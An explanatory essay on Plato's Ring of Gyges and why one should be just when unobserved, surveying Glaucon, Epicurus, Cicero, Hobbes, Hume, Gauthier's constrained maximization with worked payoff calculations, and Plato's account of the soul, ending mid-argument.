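# The Ring of Gyges and Justice Without Accountability

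## The story of the ring and the question it asks

The Ring of Gyges is a magic ring that makes its wearer invisible. It appears in Book II of Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), a dialogue about what justice is and whether people are better off being just. Glaucon, Plato's brother and one of the speakers, tells how a shepherd in the ancient kingdom of Lydia found the ring and used it to seize the throne. He then asks what reason anyone with such a ring would have to stay just. Philosophers still use the story to test theories of why people should be moral.

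In Book I, Thrasymachus argues that the unjust man lives better than the just one, until Socrates, Plato's teacher and the main speaker of the dialogue, wears him down. Glaucon thinks Thrasymachus gave up too early. He believes that the just life is better, but he has never heard a proof that satisfied him, so he takes over the case for injustice to make Socrates refute it. In *A Fresh Start*, McAleer describes Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus as believing something they know they cannot justify.

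"Justice" in their speeches means ordinary justice: keeping one's hands off other people's lives, property and rights, and giving them their due.

### The shepherd and the ring

The shepherd worked for the king of Lydia. One day, after heavy rain and an earthquake, the ground split open where his flock was grazing. He climbed down and found, among other marvels, a hollow bronze horse with little doors. The horse held a corpse, larger than a human, that wore nothing but a gold ring. He took the ring and left.

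He wore the ring to the monthly meeting where the shepherds drew up their report to the king. There he happened to turn the setting towards his palm, and the men beside him began to talk about him as if he had gone. When he turned it outwards, they could see him again. He tried this several times and it always worked. He then got himself chosen as one of the messengers to the court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom. Glaucon covers all the crimes in a single sentence and mentions no hesitation.

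In Shorey's translation of *The Republic*, which follows the manuscripts, the shepherd with the ring is an ancestor of Gyges. Benjamin Jowett's translation instead makes him Gyges himself, the ancestor of the later king Croesus. Most writers call the shepherd Gyges.

In the Greek historian Herodotus' version, given in Livius' *Herodotus on Candaules, his wife, and Gyges*, Gyges has no ring. King Candaules makes him hide in the royal bedroom to see the queen naked, and she notices him. The next morning she orders him to choose between killing the king and dying on the spot. This Gyges kills under threat, whereas nobody forces Plato's shepherd to kill.

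### Glaucon's case for injustice

Before telling the story, Glaucon sorts good things into three kinds. People welcome some, such as harmless pleasures, only for their own sake. They welcome others, such as sight, health and understanding, both for their own sake and for their results. They put up with the third kind, such as exercise, medical treatment and earning money, only for the results. Socrates puts justice in the second kind, as something people should love for both reasons. Glaucon replies that most people put it in the third, as a burden they bear for rewards and a good name.

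Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, point out that Socrates ties both being good for its own sake and being good for its consequences to happiness, because he is speaking of what a person who wants to be happy should love. On their reading, which they say is a matter of some dispute, a thing good for its own sake is part of a happy life, and a thing good for its consequences helps to bring about such a life. McAleer illustrates the difference with golf. Driving to the course is a means to playing a round, and putting is part of playing it. Glaucon wants to hear that justice is part of a happy life in the way that putting is part of golf.

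His argument for the popular view starts with the origin of justice. By nature, people say, doing wrong is good for the person who does it and suffering wrong is bad, but the suffering is worse than the doing is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a man gains 2 from robbing a neighbour and loses 5 from being robbed. If he robs once and is robbed once, he ends up 3 worse off than if neither had happened. People in that position benefit from agreeing not to rob one another, and they call the terms of the agreement "just". On this account, justice is a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong and going unpunished, and the worst, suffering wrong with no means of redress. A man strong enough to rob without ever being robbed would gain 2 each time, so he would be mad to accept the agreement.

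If this is right, people who keep the agreement do so because they are too weak to do otherwise. To show this, Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He thinks nobody would have the strength of character to leave other people's goods alone when he could take what he liked from the market, enter any house, sleep with anyone, and kill or free whomever he chose. The just man would do what the unjust man does, which Glaucon calls strong evidence that nobody is just willingly. People who knew that someone had the ring and did no wrong would think him a fool, but they would still praise him in front of each other for fear of being wronged themselves.

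Case's *Why be Moral?* compares the ring with the one in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which, unlike Gyges's ring, influences its wearer's mind. If Glaucon is right about what the shepherd did, the shepherd already wanted to do it before he climbed into the chasm.

Finally, Glaucon goes beyond the story of the ring and compares two whole lives, asking which man is happier. The perfectly unjust man is an expert at injustice. He does the greatest wrongs while enjoying the highest reputation for justice, and if a wrong comes to light, he can talk, bribe or fight his way out. He holds office, marries into whatever family he likes, wins his lawsuits, helps his friends and makes splendid offerings to the gods. The perfectly just man has nothing except his justice. He must not even seem just, because then nobody could tell whether he loved justice or the honours that come with it. So everyone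 believes he is a villain until he dies. People whip him, rack him, burn out his eyes and at last impale him.

The ring story tests how the just man and the unjust man would use the same freedom. The comparison of lives tests whether justice is still worth having when it brings torture and injustice brings rewards. Few people would choose to be the just man on the rack, but Case doubts that this proves what Glaucon needs. It may only mean that other reasons can outweigh justice, even if justice is good in itself. It might also mean that doing what one should is sometimes extremely hard.

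### What parents and poets praise

Adeimantus thinks that his brother Glaucon has left out the most important point. Glaucon reported the views of people who prefer injustice. Adeimantus adds that even the people who recommend justice praise its rewards instead of justice itself. Fathers tell their sons to be just because a just man gets a good name, and with it offices and a good marriage. Hesiod and Homer promise that the gods will send the just man acorns, bees, heavy fleeces and seas full of fish. Other poets seat the just at a banquet in the underworld, where they stay drunk forever, and have the unjust carry water in a sieve. If a man could get these rewards by merely seeming just, he would not need to be just.

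Adeimantus describes how a clever young man who grows up on such talk will reason. Hiding one's crimes for a lifetime is difficult, but so is everything great, and political clubs and teachers of rhetoric can help. The gods see everything, but perhaps they do not exist or take no interest in human affairs. If they do exist and take an interest, people know of them only through the poets, who also say that sacrifices can change the gods' minds. The young man concludes that he should do wrong and pay for the sacrifices out of the proceeds. He expects other rites to spare him punishment after death. Adeimantus thus fills a gap in his brother's story, in which the ring hid the shepherd only from human beings.

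He therefore demands that Socrates explain what justice and injustice do to the person who has them in his soul, whether or not gods and men can see them. He complains that no poet or prose writer has ever done this. If people had heard such an explanation from childhood, he says, they would not have to guard against one another, because each would keep watch over himself.

Together the two speeches make up Glaucon's challenge, which is to show that being just is better for a person than being unjust, even when nobody will ever know which he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* notes that Socrates doesn't have to prove that the just man is happy on the rack, only that the just are always better off, or nearer to happiness, than the unjust.

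### Three claims that are easy to run together

The case for injustice combines a claim about psychology, that everyone would do wrong with the ring, a claim about reasons, that they would be right to, and a claim about happiness, that the unjust life would be better for them. Glaucon moves between them almost without a break, saying that every man who thinks he can safely do wrong does it, that every man believes injustice benefits him more than justice, and that this belief is true.

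Each of these claims can be true while another is false. The table uses the example of a single ring-bearer, meaning anyone who can act undetected, and a stranger's property.

| True | False | How this could be |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Reasons | He steals, though he has better reason not to. The temptation is too strong for him. |
| Reasons | Psychology | He would be right to steal, but a strict upbringing keeps his hands at his sides. |
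| Psychology | Happiness | He steals because he expects a better life from it, and he is mistaken. |
| Happiness | Psychology | Stealing would give him a better life, but he cares about the owner and leaves the goods alone. |
| Happiness | Reasons | Stealing would give him a better life, but the owner's right is reason enough not to. |
| Reasons | Happiness | He steals a drug to save a dying child. He has good reason to do it, and the theft troubles him for the rest of his life. |

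Glaucon himself describes someone like the man in the second row. He mentions a ring-bearer who takes nothing and is considered a fool, which implies that such a person is at least possible. Adeimantus also allows for exceptions: people with something divine in their nature that makes them despise injustice, and people who have come to know that justice is best. So the "everyone" in the claim about psychology is too strong even by the brothers' own accounts.

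Morris and Singpurwalla state the premise needed to get from happiness to reasons, which is that people have reason to do only what promotes their own happiness. Someone who rejects it can admit that the shepherd's life went splendidly and still hold that he had decisive reason to leave the king alone. Psychology alone does not establish what people have reason to do, since the fact that everyone would do something does not make it right or even sensible. Lander University's *Introduction to Ethical Studies* gives the usual names for two positions that readers often confuse here. Psychological egoism is the view that all people do seek their own interest, and ethical egoism is the view that they all should.

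The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. McAleer suggests that on a question about human nature, a thought experiment should perhaps give way to psychology and evolutionary biology; if most people in some society feel sure they would act like Gyges, that may reveal more about the society than about human beings. Case thinks Glaucon exaggerates. Most people with the ring would cross some moral lines, but they would not all behave like psychopaths, and some would probably use it to do good. Researchers can observe what people do when they expect no one to catch them, but such observations could not settle whether those people acted rightly. The claim about happiness depends on what makes a good life, and it is the one Plato tries to refute at length in the rest of the dialogue.

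### A simple model of the choice

Economists model the reasoning that Glaucon attributes to the shepherd. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. People become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, while their basic motives are the same. Glaucon makes a similar claim about the just man and the unjust man, who he says would act alike if their circumstances were the same.

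Take a person who cares only about gain. Let g be what he gains by cheating, p the chance that someone catches him, and L what he loses if that happens. With probability p he ends up with g − L, and with probability 1 − p he keeps the whole of g. On average he gets

p(g − L) + (1 − p)g = g − pL.

He cheats when this is more than zero, that is, when g is greater than p times L.

Suppose the gain g is 100 and the loss L is 1,000. If the chance p of being caught is 0.2, the expected loss is 200, twice the gain, and he stays honest. If p is 0, the expected loss is 0 and he cheats. The expected loss equals the gain when p is 0.1. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, uses the same figures to explain deterrence. A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

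L must include everything the cheat could lose, such as his reputation, the help of people who will no longer deal with him, and the gain itself if he has to return it. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 is also exactly as bad as a certain loss of 100. Many people would fear the gamble more, and Becker's own version accounts for this by measuring utility instead of money.

An ordinary thief's risk of being convicted at least once grows with each offence. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If p is 0.2, a man who cheats ten times has a chance of about 0.89 of being convicted at least once. For the ring-bearer, p is 0, so the chance stays at 0 however often he cheats, and the size of the penalty makes no difference. He would still cheat for a single coin if a legislator raised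 the penalty, L, from 1,000 to a million.

The product p times L can also be zero because L is zero. A tyrant who robs his subjects openly, so that p is 1, loses nothing because nobody can punish him. Impunity is freedom from punishment, whether or not anyone sees the act. The ring gives impunity through secrecy. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man also has protection like the tyrant's, since he can call on money, friends and force when a crime is discovered.

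### What the ring removes and what it leaves

An external check is anything outside a person that makes them worse off for doing wrong: detection, punishment, loss of reputation, or loss of help they need. The ring removes detection, and with it punishment and disgrace, to the extent that they depend on somebody knowing who did the deed. Glaucon concludes that the wearer could live among human beings as the equal of a god, but that overstates the power of a ring that only makes him invisible.

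The ring makes its wearer invisible, but others can still wound him. A guard who hears his footsteps can strike at the sound. The wearer can also fall ill, and he has to sleep somewhere.

Even with the ring, the shepherd still needed other people. The queen helped him kill the king, so from then on at least one person knew what he was and could have betrayed him. As king he had to let people see him, and he needed soldiers and servants who would obey. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Morris and Singpurwalla quote, makes the more general point that human beings are neither all-powerful nor self-sufficient, and that they find value in living and working with others that no solitary creature could have.

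Turning the ring's setting inwards hid the shepherd from the men beside him, but he still knew he had committed murder. Answers to Glaucon differ on whether that knowledge must harm him.

Gyges has a body and needs other people because he is human, but one can imagine a mind with neither a body nor that need. An upload is a hypothetical working copy of a particular human mind, run on a computer. It would start with that person's memories and character, and depending on how and where it ran, it might face fewer external checks than Gyges did.

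## The view that justice is a bargain among people who can hurt each other

Glaucon tells his story about the origin of justice to belittle justice. Several later philosophers accepted most of the story but saw nothing shameful in it. If people who can hurt one another all live better under rules against killing, robbing and cheating, they have a good reason to keep those rules, whether or not they love justice.

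The view has a lot in its favour. It does not assume that people are kind, or that justice exists apart from human dealings. Two villages that hate each other can agree to stop burning crops because each is tired of losing its own. The view also explains why the rules vary from place to place, since what people need from their neighbours varies too.

This view also offers an answer to someone who asks what he gains by being moral. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, distinguishes two replies. One can tell him that morality does not have to be justified by his interests, or one can accept his demand and try to show that it is rational for him, given his own interests, to be moral. Philosophers who see justice as a bargain usually give the second reply. The ring is a hard case for them because its wearer can hurt other people, who have great difficulty hurting him back.

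### Epicurus and the fear of discovery

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought the best life was a pleasant one, by which he mostly meant a life free from pain and worry. His *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short sayings, defines natural justice as an agreement for mutual benefit, in which people promise not to harm one another so that none of them is harmed. According to the translator's note to *Principal Doctrines, 31*, the Greek word for this agreement could mean a treaty between two cities to protect their trade.

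Doctrine 33 adds that justice is nothing in itself and exists only where people have made such an agreement. *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* (2022) notes that this looks like an attack on Plato. Epicurus also accepts that a law is just while it serves everyone's advantage and stops being just if circumstances change and it is no longer useful.

In Doctrine 34, Epicurus says that injustice, or breaking the agreement, is bad not in itself but because the wrongdoer fears that he will not escape the people whose job is to punish him. According to Doctrine 35, this fear never goes away, because even a man who has broken the agreement in secret countless times cannot be sure until he dies that nobody will find out.

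This adds a harm that the simple model of crime leaves out. In that model, a thief loses something only if he is caught, but Epicurus' thief suffers from worry even if he never is. Suppose a theft gains him 100 and fear of discovery takes away 10 a year. After ten years the fear has cancelled out his gain, and he is still afraid. NewEpicurean's *Doctrines 31-40* includes part of a speech for the Epicureans by the Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero, in which the speaker says that a man with injustice in his heart never has a moment's rest.

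*Social Contract in Epicureanism* presents the virtue of justice as an unfailing disposition to keep such agreements. On this reading, keeping an agreement brings the benefit of that agreement, and never breaking any also brings freedom from distress. This helps explain why an Epicurean would not cheat whenever the odds looked good, since working out the odds each time would bring a new worry.

Glaucon said that people keep the agreement only because they are too weak to break it. *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* describes a more charitable Epicurean account, in which laws and penalties appeared when friendly relations in communities weakened and people forgot how useful justice was to them. People who remember its usefulness would not need the penalties.

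Epicurus also has a reply to Glaucon that does not depend on fear. He says that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, while the riches people want because of groundless opinions have no end. A person who understands this does not need anything that he can get only through struggle. He would have little use for the ring, and he would leave the throne of Lydia alone because he did not want it. However, this reply covers only luxuries. A hungry Epicurean's desire for an unguarded loaf of bread is natural, so the reply gives him no reason not to steal it.

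For Epicurus, the only reason to avoid injustice is the fear of discovery, and that fear depends on uncertainty. If a thief knows that his ring will always hide him, Doctrine 35 does not apply to him, and according to Doctrine 34 nothing else was bad about the theft. The Greek writer Plutarch reports that Epicurus once asked himself whether a wise man would break the law if he knew that nobody would find out, and replied that it was not easy to give a simple answer.

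### Cicero's complaint

In *De Officiis* (translated by Walter Miller in 1913), a book on duties addressed to his son, Cicero complains about philosophers who dismissed Plato's story because no such ring could exist. He does not name them, but he probably means Epicureans. Cicero agrees that the ring is impossible, but he asks what they would do if it were possible and neither gods nor men would ever know or even suspect what they had done.

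He thinks they have only two answers. If they say they would do whatever profited them, they admit to being criminals at heart. If they say they would hold back, they admit that people should avoid some acts because of what those acts are. Either way, objecting that the ring is impossible does not help them.

An Epicurean could reply that he is advising people who will never own such a ring. A doctor who warns a patient against a poison does not have to say what the patient should do if the poison were harmless. This reply is reasonable as a defense of practical advice, which may be all that Epicurus wanted to give, but it does not answer Glaucon's challenge. In ordinary life the honest course is often also the safe one, and Cicero insists on an answer because the ring makes dishonesty safe.

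### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a more systematic account of the bargain. He starts from the observation that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Where no government keeps them in awe, everyone is therefore a threat to everyone else, and Hobbes calls this condition war. To escape it, people make covenants, or binding agreements, and set up a power that can enforce them.

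In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, "Of Other Laws of Nature", Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to keep a covenant. He argues that nothing is unjust before there is a government, because a promise does not bind two people when each has reason to fear that the other will break it.

Hobbes then brings in an opponent called the Foole. The name comes from a psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God (Springborg, 2010, *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*). Hobbes's Foole says that there is no justice. He accepts that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them, but he asks whether breaking one may sometimes be reasonable, above all when a man would gain so much that he could ignore both what other people thought of him and what they could do to him. One example is an heir who kills his father to get the crown.

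The reply in *Of Other Laws of Nature* is about covenants where the other side has already done its part, or where a government can make both sides perform. Hobbes first argues that an act foreseeably likely to destroy the person who does it is unreasonable even if luck makes it turn out well, as when a man bets his house on one roll of the dice and wins.

Hobbes next argues that people need allies, whom he calls confederates. In a state of war, nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or cleverness, so he depends on a group whose members defend one another. Someone who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him can count only on himself. A group would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes for his safety.

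Hobbes's argument fits the simple model of the choice. Suppose that belonging to the group is worth 5 a year to a man for the next twenty years, or 100 in total, and that betraying it would bring him 30. If the chance of discovery is higher than 0.3, he loses on average by betraying it. Hobbes is in effect claiming that no one is ever entitled to assume that the chance is low enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

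That is easier to believe of a man who announces his policy than of one who keeps it secret, and Hobbes writes that the Foole speaks in his heart and only sometimes with his tongue. A silent cheat who has avoided detection for twenty years has some evidence that he is good at it. Hobbes is more convincing about seizing a throne. He says that the attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to do the same to him.

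The ring reduces the chance of discovery to 0, but its wearer may still need allies, as the shepherd needed the queen. To a man who needs no allies, the group would be worth nothing instead of 100, so he would lose nothing if it threw him out. He could commit his crimes in front of witnesses, and Hobbes's reply would give him no reason to stop.

The Foole raises almost exactly this case. He asks whether it would be against reason to get the kingdom of God by unjust violence "when it is impossible to receive hurt by it". Hobbes answers that the only imaginable way to win that kingdom is to keep one's covenants. He rejects the condition without saying what would follow if it held, so Cicero could have made the same complaint about him that he made about the philosophers of his own day.

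In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, while discussing God, Hobbes argues that anyone with irresistible power naturally has dominion over everyone else. By nature, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule all the others. People gave up this right for the sake of safety because none of them could enforce it. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up and could have ruled the rest as he saw fit. Hobbes says that God's right to rule and afflict human beings comes from this power, not from having created them.

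Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so a ring-bearer who had been irresistible from the start could not be unjust, because he would never have made one. The shepherd was the king's subject before he found the ring, so Hobbes could call him unjust. But if the ring had also freed the shepherd from needing anyone's help, Hobbes could not have given him a reason to care about being unjust.

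### The circumstances of justice

The Scottish philosopher David Hume saw that the bargain depends on certain conditions, and he described what happens without them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a world so abundant that everyone has all they could want. People there might be kind, brave and generous, but nobody would have thought of justice, because rules about property would have no use. He also considers extreme shortage, and thinks that after a shipwreck nobody does wrong by grabbing whatever will keep them afloat, regardless of who owns it.

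The American philosopher John Rawls later called these in-between conditions "the circumstances of justice". Morris and Singpurwalla list the usual ones. Goods are moderately scarce, and people are roughly equal in physical and mental power and vulnerable to attack by others. People also know all this, and know that their interests partly conflict and partly agree. Rawls accepted these conditions but not Hobbes's understanding of the bargain. He asks what principles people would choose if they did not know how strong or talented they were, so that nobody could use their strength to get better terms.

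Hume tests the condition of equality by imagining a rational species that lives among human beings but is too weak in body and mind to resist them or ever make them feel its anger. He says that "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently. But people would not, properly speaking, be bound by justice in dealing with them, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted for themselves. He thinks human beings are plainly in this position with regard to animals.

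Epicurus similarly says in Doctrine 32 that there is neither justice nor injustice towards animals that cannot make an agreement, or towards peoples who cannot or will not make one. Hume's creatures are rational, so presumably they could make promises and understand other people's, but Hume still excludes them because nobody needs to fear them.

Whether people owe the creatures justice or only gentleness makes a great difference to them. Justice would let them demand what they are owed, as a worker demands his wages, rather than hope for it, as a beggar hopes for alms. Gentleness would rule out cruelty, and a kind master might leave them most of what they have, but they could not complain that he had taken what was theirs.

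Morris and Singpurwalla suggest that Gyges, when wearing the ring, would stand to other people roughly as people stand to Hume's creatures. One may then worry that he would treat other people as most people treat animals. On Hume's account he would still have a duty not to be cruel, so murdering the king would be wrong, but taking the king's treasure might not count as theft.

Hume seems right that rules of property would be unlikely to grow up between masters and creatures who could not resist them. His second claim, that the masters would do the creatures no injustice by taking whatever they liked, is harder to accept. A critic can reply that a person's right to his coat does not disappear when a stronger man comes into the room. If it did, the people who most need the protection of justice would have the weakest claim to it. Hume knew that this idea could be abused. He goes on to say that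 Europeans were so much more powerful than American Indians that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the masters' position, and that they abandoned justice, and even humanity, in their treatment of the Indians.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier tried to improve on Hobbes's answer to the Foole. Hobbes argued that cheats have to fear what happens if they are caught. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that being the kind of person who does not cheat can be an advantage, because people choose their partners by character.

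He uses the prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff illustrates it with two armed people in Hobbes's state of war, each of whom must decide whether to give up the use of force. "Cooperate" means giving it up and "defect" means keeping it. Gauthier's values for the outcomes run from 0 to 1. A person does best, getting 1, by exploiting someone who cooperates. If both cooperate, each gets u'', which is less than 1. If neither cooperates, each gets u', which is smaller still. A person who cooperates with a defector gets 0. In the table, u'' is 2/3 and u' is 1/3.

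| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 1/3 |

If the other person cooperates, you get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating. If he defects, you get 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You therefore do better by defecting whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So you both defect and get 1/3 each, when you could each have had 2/3 by cooperating. An agreement to cooperate does not help by itself, because each of you still does better by breaking it.

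Gauthier calls a person who reasons like this a straightforward maximizer. He keeps an agreement only if keeping it brings him more than breaking it. A constrained maximizer is prepared to keep fair agreements even when she could gain more by breaking them. But she cooperates only when she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, so she defects when she thinks the other person will defect.

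Suppose first that everyone can see what kind of person everyone else is, and let r be the chance that the next person you meet is a constrained maximizer. A straightforward maximizer finds no one willing to cooperate with him, so he always gets u'. A constrained maximizer gets u'' when she meets another constrained maximizer, and u' the rest of the time. Her average is ru'' + (1 − r)u', which is more than u' whenever r is greater than 0. In Mintoff's account, the argument holds only because people can tell the two kinds apart.

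Mintoff points out that it doesn't follow that two constrained maximizers will cooperate when they meet, or that they won't. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, so each may wait for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggests avoiding the circle by having each person look for a separate trait in the other, such as being ready to return cooperation when someone else has moved first.

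Real people are not transparent, and Gauthier goes on to consider people who are translucent, meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, but make mistakes. This takes two more probabilities. (The p here has nothing to do with the chance of getting caught in the model of crime.)

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
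- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to see what he is, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

A straightforward maximizer can expect u' from most meetings. With probability rq he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, and then he gets 1, which is 1 − u' more than usual. On average he gets

u' + rq(1 − u').

A constrained maximizer also starts from u'. With probability rp she meets another of her kind and they cooperate, which gives her an extra u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q a straightforward maximizer exploits her, and she loses the u' she would otherwise have had. On average she gets

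u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

She does better than he does if

rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu' > rq(1 − u').

Adding (1 − r)qu' to both sides and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The left side compares how well honest people find each other with how often cheats deceive them. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what honest partners gain by cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting cheats, and it grows as honest people become rarer.

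With u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must be greater than 3. If constrained maximizers recognize each other with probability 0.8, and each cheat they meet exploits them with probability 0.2, p/q is 4. They then average about 0.43, against 0.40 for the cheats. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, p/q is only 2 and the cheats do better, averaging about 0.42 against 0.38 for the constrained maximizers.

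The threshold depends heavily on how many people are constrained maximizers. It falls to about 2.1 if nine in ten are, and rises to 11 if only one in ten is. Gauthier's argument therefore works best where most people are already honest, and it gives someone surrounded by dishonest people little reason to start being honest.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen extends the calculation to cover accidental exploitation and examines what values the probabilities can take, but he still finds the argument defective. He writes that it arguably works only for a single reasoner who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's newcomer treats everyone else's character as fixed while she chooses her own. If the others are rational too, they are making the same choice at the same time, and her best choice depends on theirs.

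Mintoff mentions another way to resist Gauthier. One can grant that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer and still deny that it is rational to act like one when the time comes. For example, a merchant whose real honesty won his partners' trust may later find himself alone with the cash box, when his honesty will bring him no further benefit.

### Someone whom others cannot read

Gauthier's argument does better than Hobbes's against a person who has only the shepherd's ring. The ring hides what a man does, but he has to take it off to make an agreement, and then others can see his face and hear how he talks. If they can tell that he would rob them whenever it was safe, they will turn him away, even though they have never caught him doing anything wrong. To be accepted, he would also need to hide his character. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man does this, since everyone takes him for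 just. So does Hume's "sensible knave", who is generally honest but takes advantage of every safe exception.

If nobody can tell constrained maximizers from cheats, constrained maximizers have to treat everyone alike. If they cooperate with everyone, they are as certain to be exploited by the cheats they meet as to cooperate with each other, so p and q are equal and p/q is 1. But the first term on the right side of Gauthier's condition is always more than 1, because exploiting someone is worth more than cooperating with him. The condition therefore fails whatever the exact values are. If constrained maximizers cooperate with nobody, they get u' like everyone else and gain nothing from their honesty.

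The problem is just as bad if only one person is unreadable. Let s be the chance that other people cooperate with him. They can't tell whether he is honest, so s is the same either way. If he always defects, he gets 1 with probability s and u' otherwise. The best an honest man in his place could do is cooperate exactly when the other person does, which gives him u'' with probability s and u' otherwise. With s = 1/2 and the values in the table, the cheat averages 2/3 and the honest man 1/2. The cheat does better whenever s is more than 0.

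Gauthier also can't appeal to the honest character the man may have formed before he became unreadable. Gauthier holds that a disposition is rational if having it brings a person the most utility. By that test, a man others can no longer read would do better to lose his honesty, if he could. Biologists' models of reputation have a similar problem, because they too depend on people finding out enough about one another to choose whom to help.

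### Partners and strangers

Gauthier has another reply to Glaucon, which does not depend on people being able to read each other. He argues that people find a value in working with others that no solitary creature could have. In the passage that Morris and Singpurwalla quote, he says Glaucon is therefore wrong to treat justice as a second-best way of getting what a stronger person could get without it. A man cannot play a string quartet by himself, even if he steals all the instruments, and if he cheats the other players, he loses part of what he valued in playing with them.

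If so, the numbers in the table are wrong for such a person. Suppose he values a real partnership at 2/3 but exploiting his partner at only 1/2, because he would have the money but would have spoiled the partnership. He then does better by cooperating with a willing partner, even if nobody could find out that he had cheated. For someone with friends or colleagues he cares about, this is a much better answer than the threat of losing allies, and it would apply to the shepherd as long as he wanted company.

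Morris and Singpurwalla object that Glaucon could accept all this. People need companions, so they have reason to be just to the companions they choose, but it does not follow that they have reason to be just to anyone else. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates observes that a gang of robbers cannot get anything done if its members wrong one another, but robbers can treat each other fairly and still rob other people.

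Gauthier's formula has the same limit. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed. Those people must also be possible partners, since the whole benefit comes from working with them. A merchant might never cheat a business partner but steal purses from travellers he finds asleep on the road. Even if his partners know exactly what he is like, they can go on trusting him as long as he robs only strangers.

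## Plato's answer that injustice harms the person who commits it

A merchant who robs sleeping travellers but deals fairly with his partners keeps everything his partners could take from him. Plato thinks the robbery still harms him because it damages his soul. If that is true, the ring cannot protect him from this harm, since it only hides him from other people.

Socrates spends most of the *Republic* arguing that injustice harms the person who commits it. He explains what it means for a person to be just, compares justice with bodily health, and in Books VIII and IX offers three proofs that the just life is happier.

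### The parts of the soul

Socrates starts with a city, where he thinks justice will be easier to see. His ideal city has three classes: rulers who know what is good for everyone, soldiers who defend the city, and farmers and craftsmen who supply what it needs. The city is just when each class does its own work and leaves the others to do theirs. A carpenter and a cobbler can swap tools with little harm, but a craftsman who pushes his way into government can ruin the city. Socrates adds that he must still check whether a single soul also has three parts, and that an exact answer would take a longer and harder inquiry.

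Socrates checks this by looking at inner conflict. He assumes that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while waving his arms is no exception, because one part of him is at rest while another part moves. So if a soul wants something and resists it at the same moment, it must have at least two parts.

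A thirsty man who refuses to drink has a conflict of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone about to have surgery. Socrates insists that thirst is a desire simply for drink, not for hot, cold or good drink. If thirst were a desire for good drink, it alone might explain why the man refuses a harmful one. Because thirst only makes him want to drink, something else must hold him back, namely his judgment that drinking would be bad for him. Socrates attributes this judgment to one part of the soul, reason, and the thirst to another, appetite.

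Socrates finds the third part of the soul in a story about Leontius. In Jowett's translation in *The Complete Plato*, Leontius is walking up from the port of Athens when he notices dead bodies at the place of execution. He wants to look but is also disgusted. He covers his eyes for a while, then gives in, forces them open and runs up to the corpses, furious with himself. Since his anger opposes his desire, it must belong to a different part, which Socrates calls spirit. Spirit drives people to seek honour and victory. It also differs from reason, because animals and small children have spirit but lack reason.

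Leontius's shame came from himself, since nobody was threatening him, but it did not stop him. In Book X, Plato has Glaucon agree that a grieving man controls himself better when his equals are watching, and that when he is alone he does many things he would not want anyone to see. A soul that could be trusted with the ring would have to control itself even when nobody was watching.

Scholars dispute whether these examples establish exactly three parts of the soul. Some doubt that Leontius reveals a third, and others think appetite has so many internal conflicts that it would need to be divided further. The answer to Glaucon depends on the idea that a person's motives can be in good or bad order, and little in it depends on the number of parts.

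### Justice as good order

Socrates defines the main virtues as conditions of these parts:

- A person is wise when reason knows what is good for each part and for the whole soul.
- He is courageous when spirit holds to reason's view of what he should fear, whatever pains or pleasures he faces.
- He is moderate when all three parts agree that reason should rule.
- He is just when each part does its own work.

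The last of these is psychic justice. A person who has it must also have the other three virtues, because a part of the soul that lacks its virtue is not doing its work.

The rule of reason differs from self-control. A bookkeeper might steal a small sum from his employer every month, yet drink little, quarrel with nobody, never take more than he planned and spend the money on a comfortable house. With the ring, he would never be caught. Is anything in his soul out of order?

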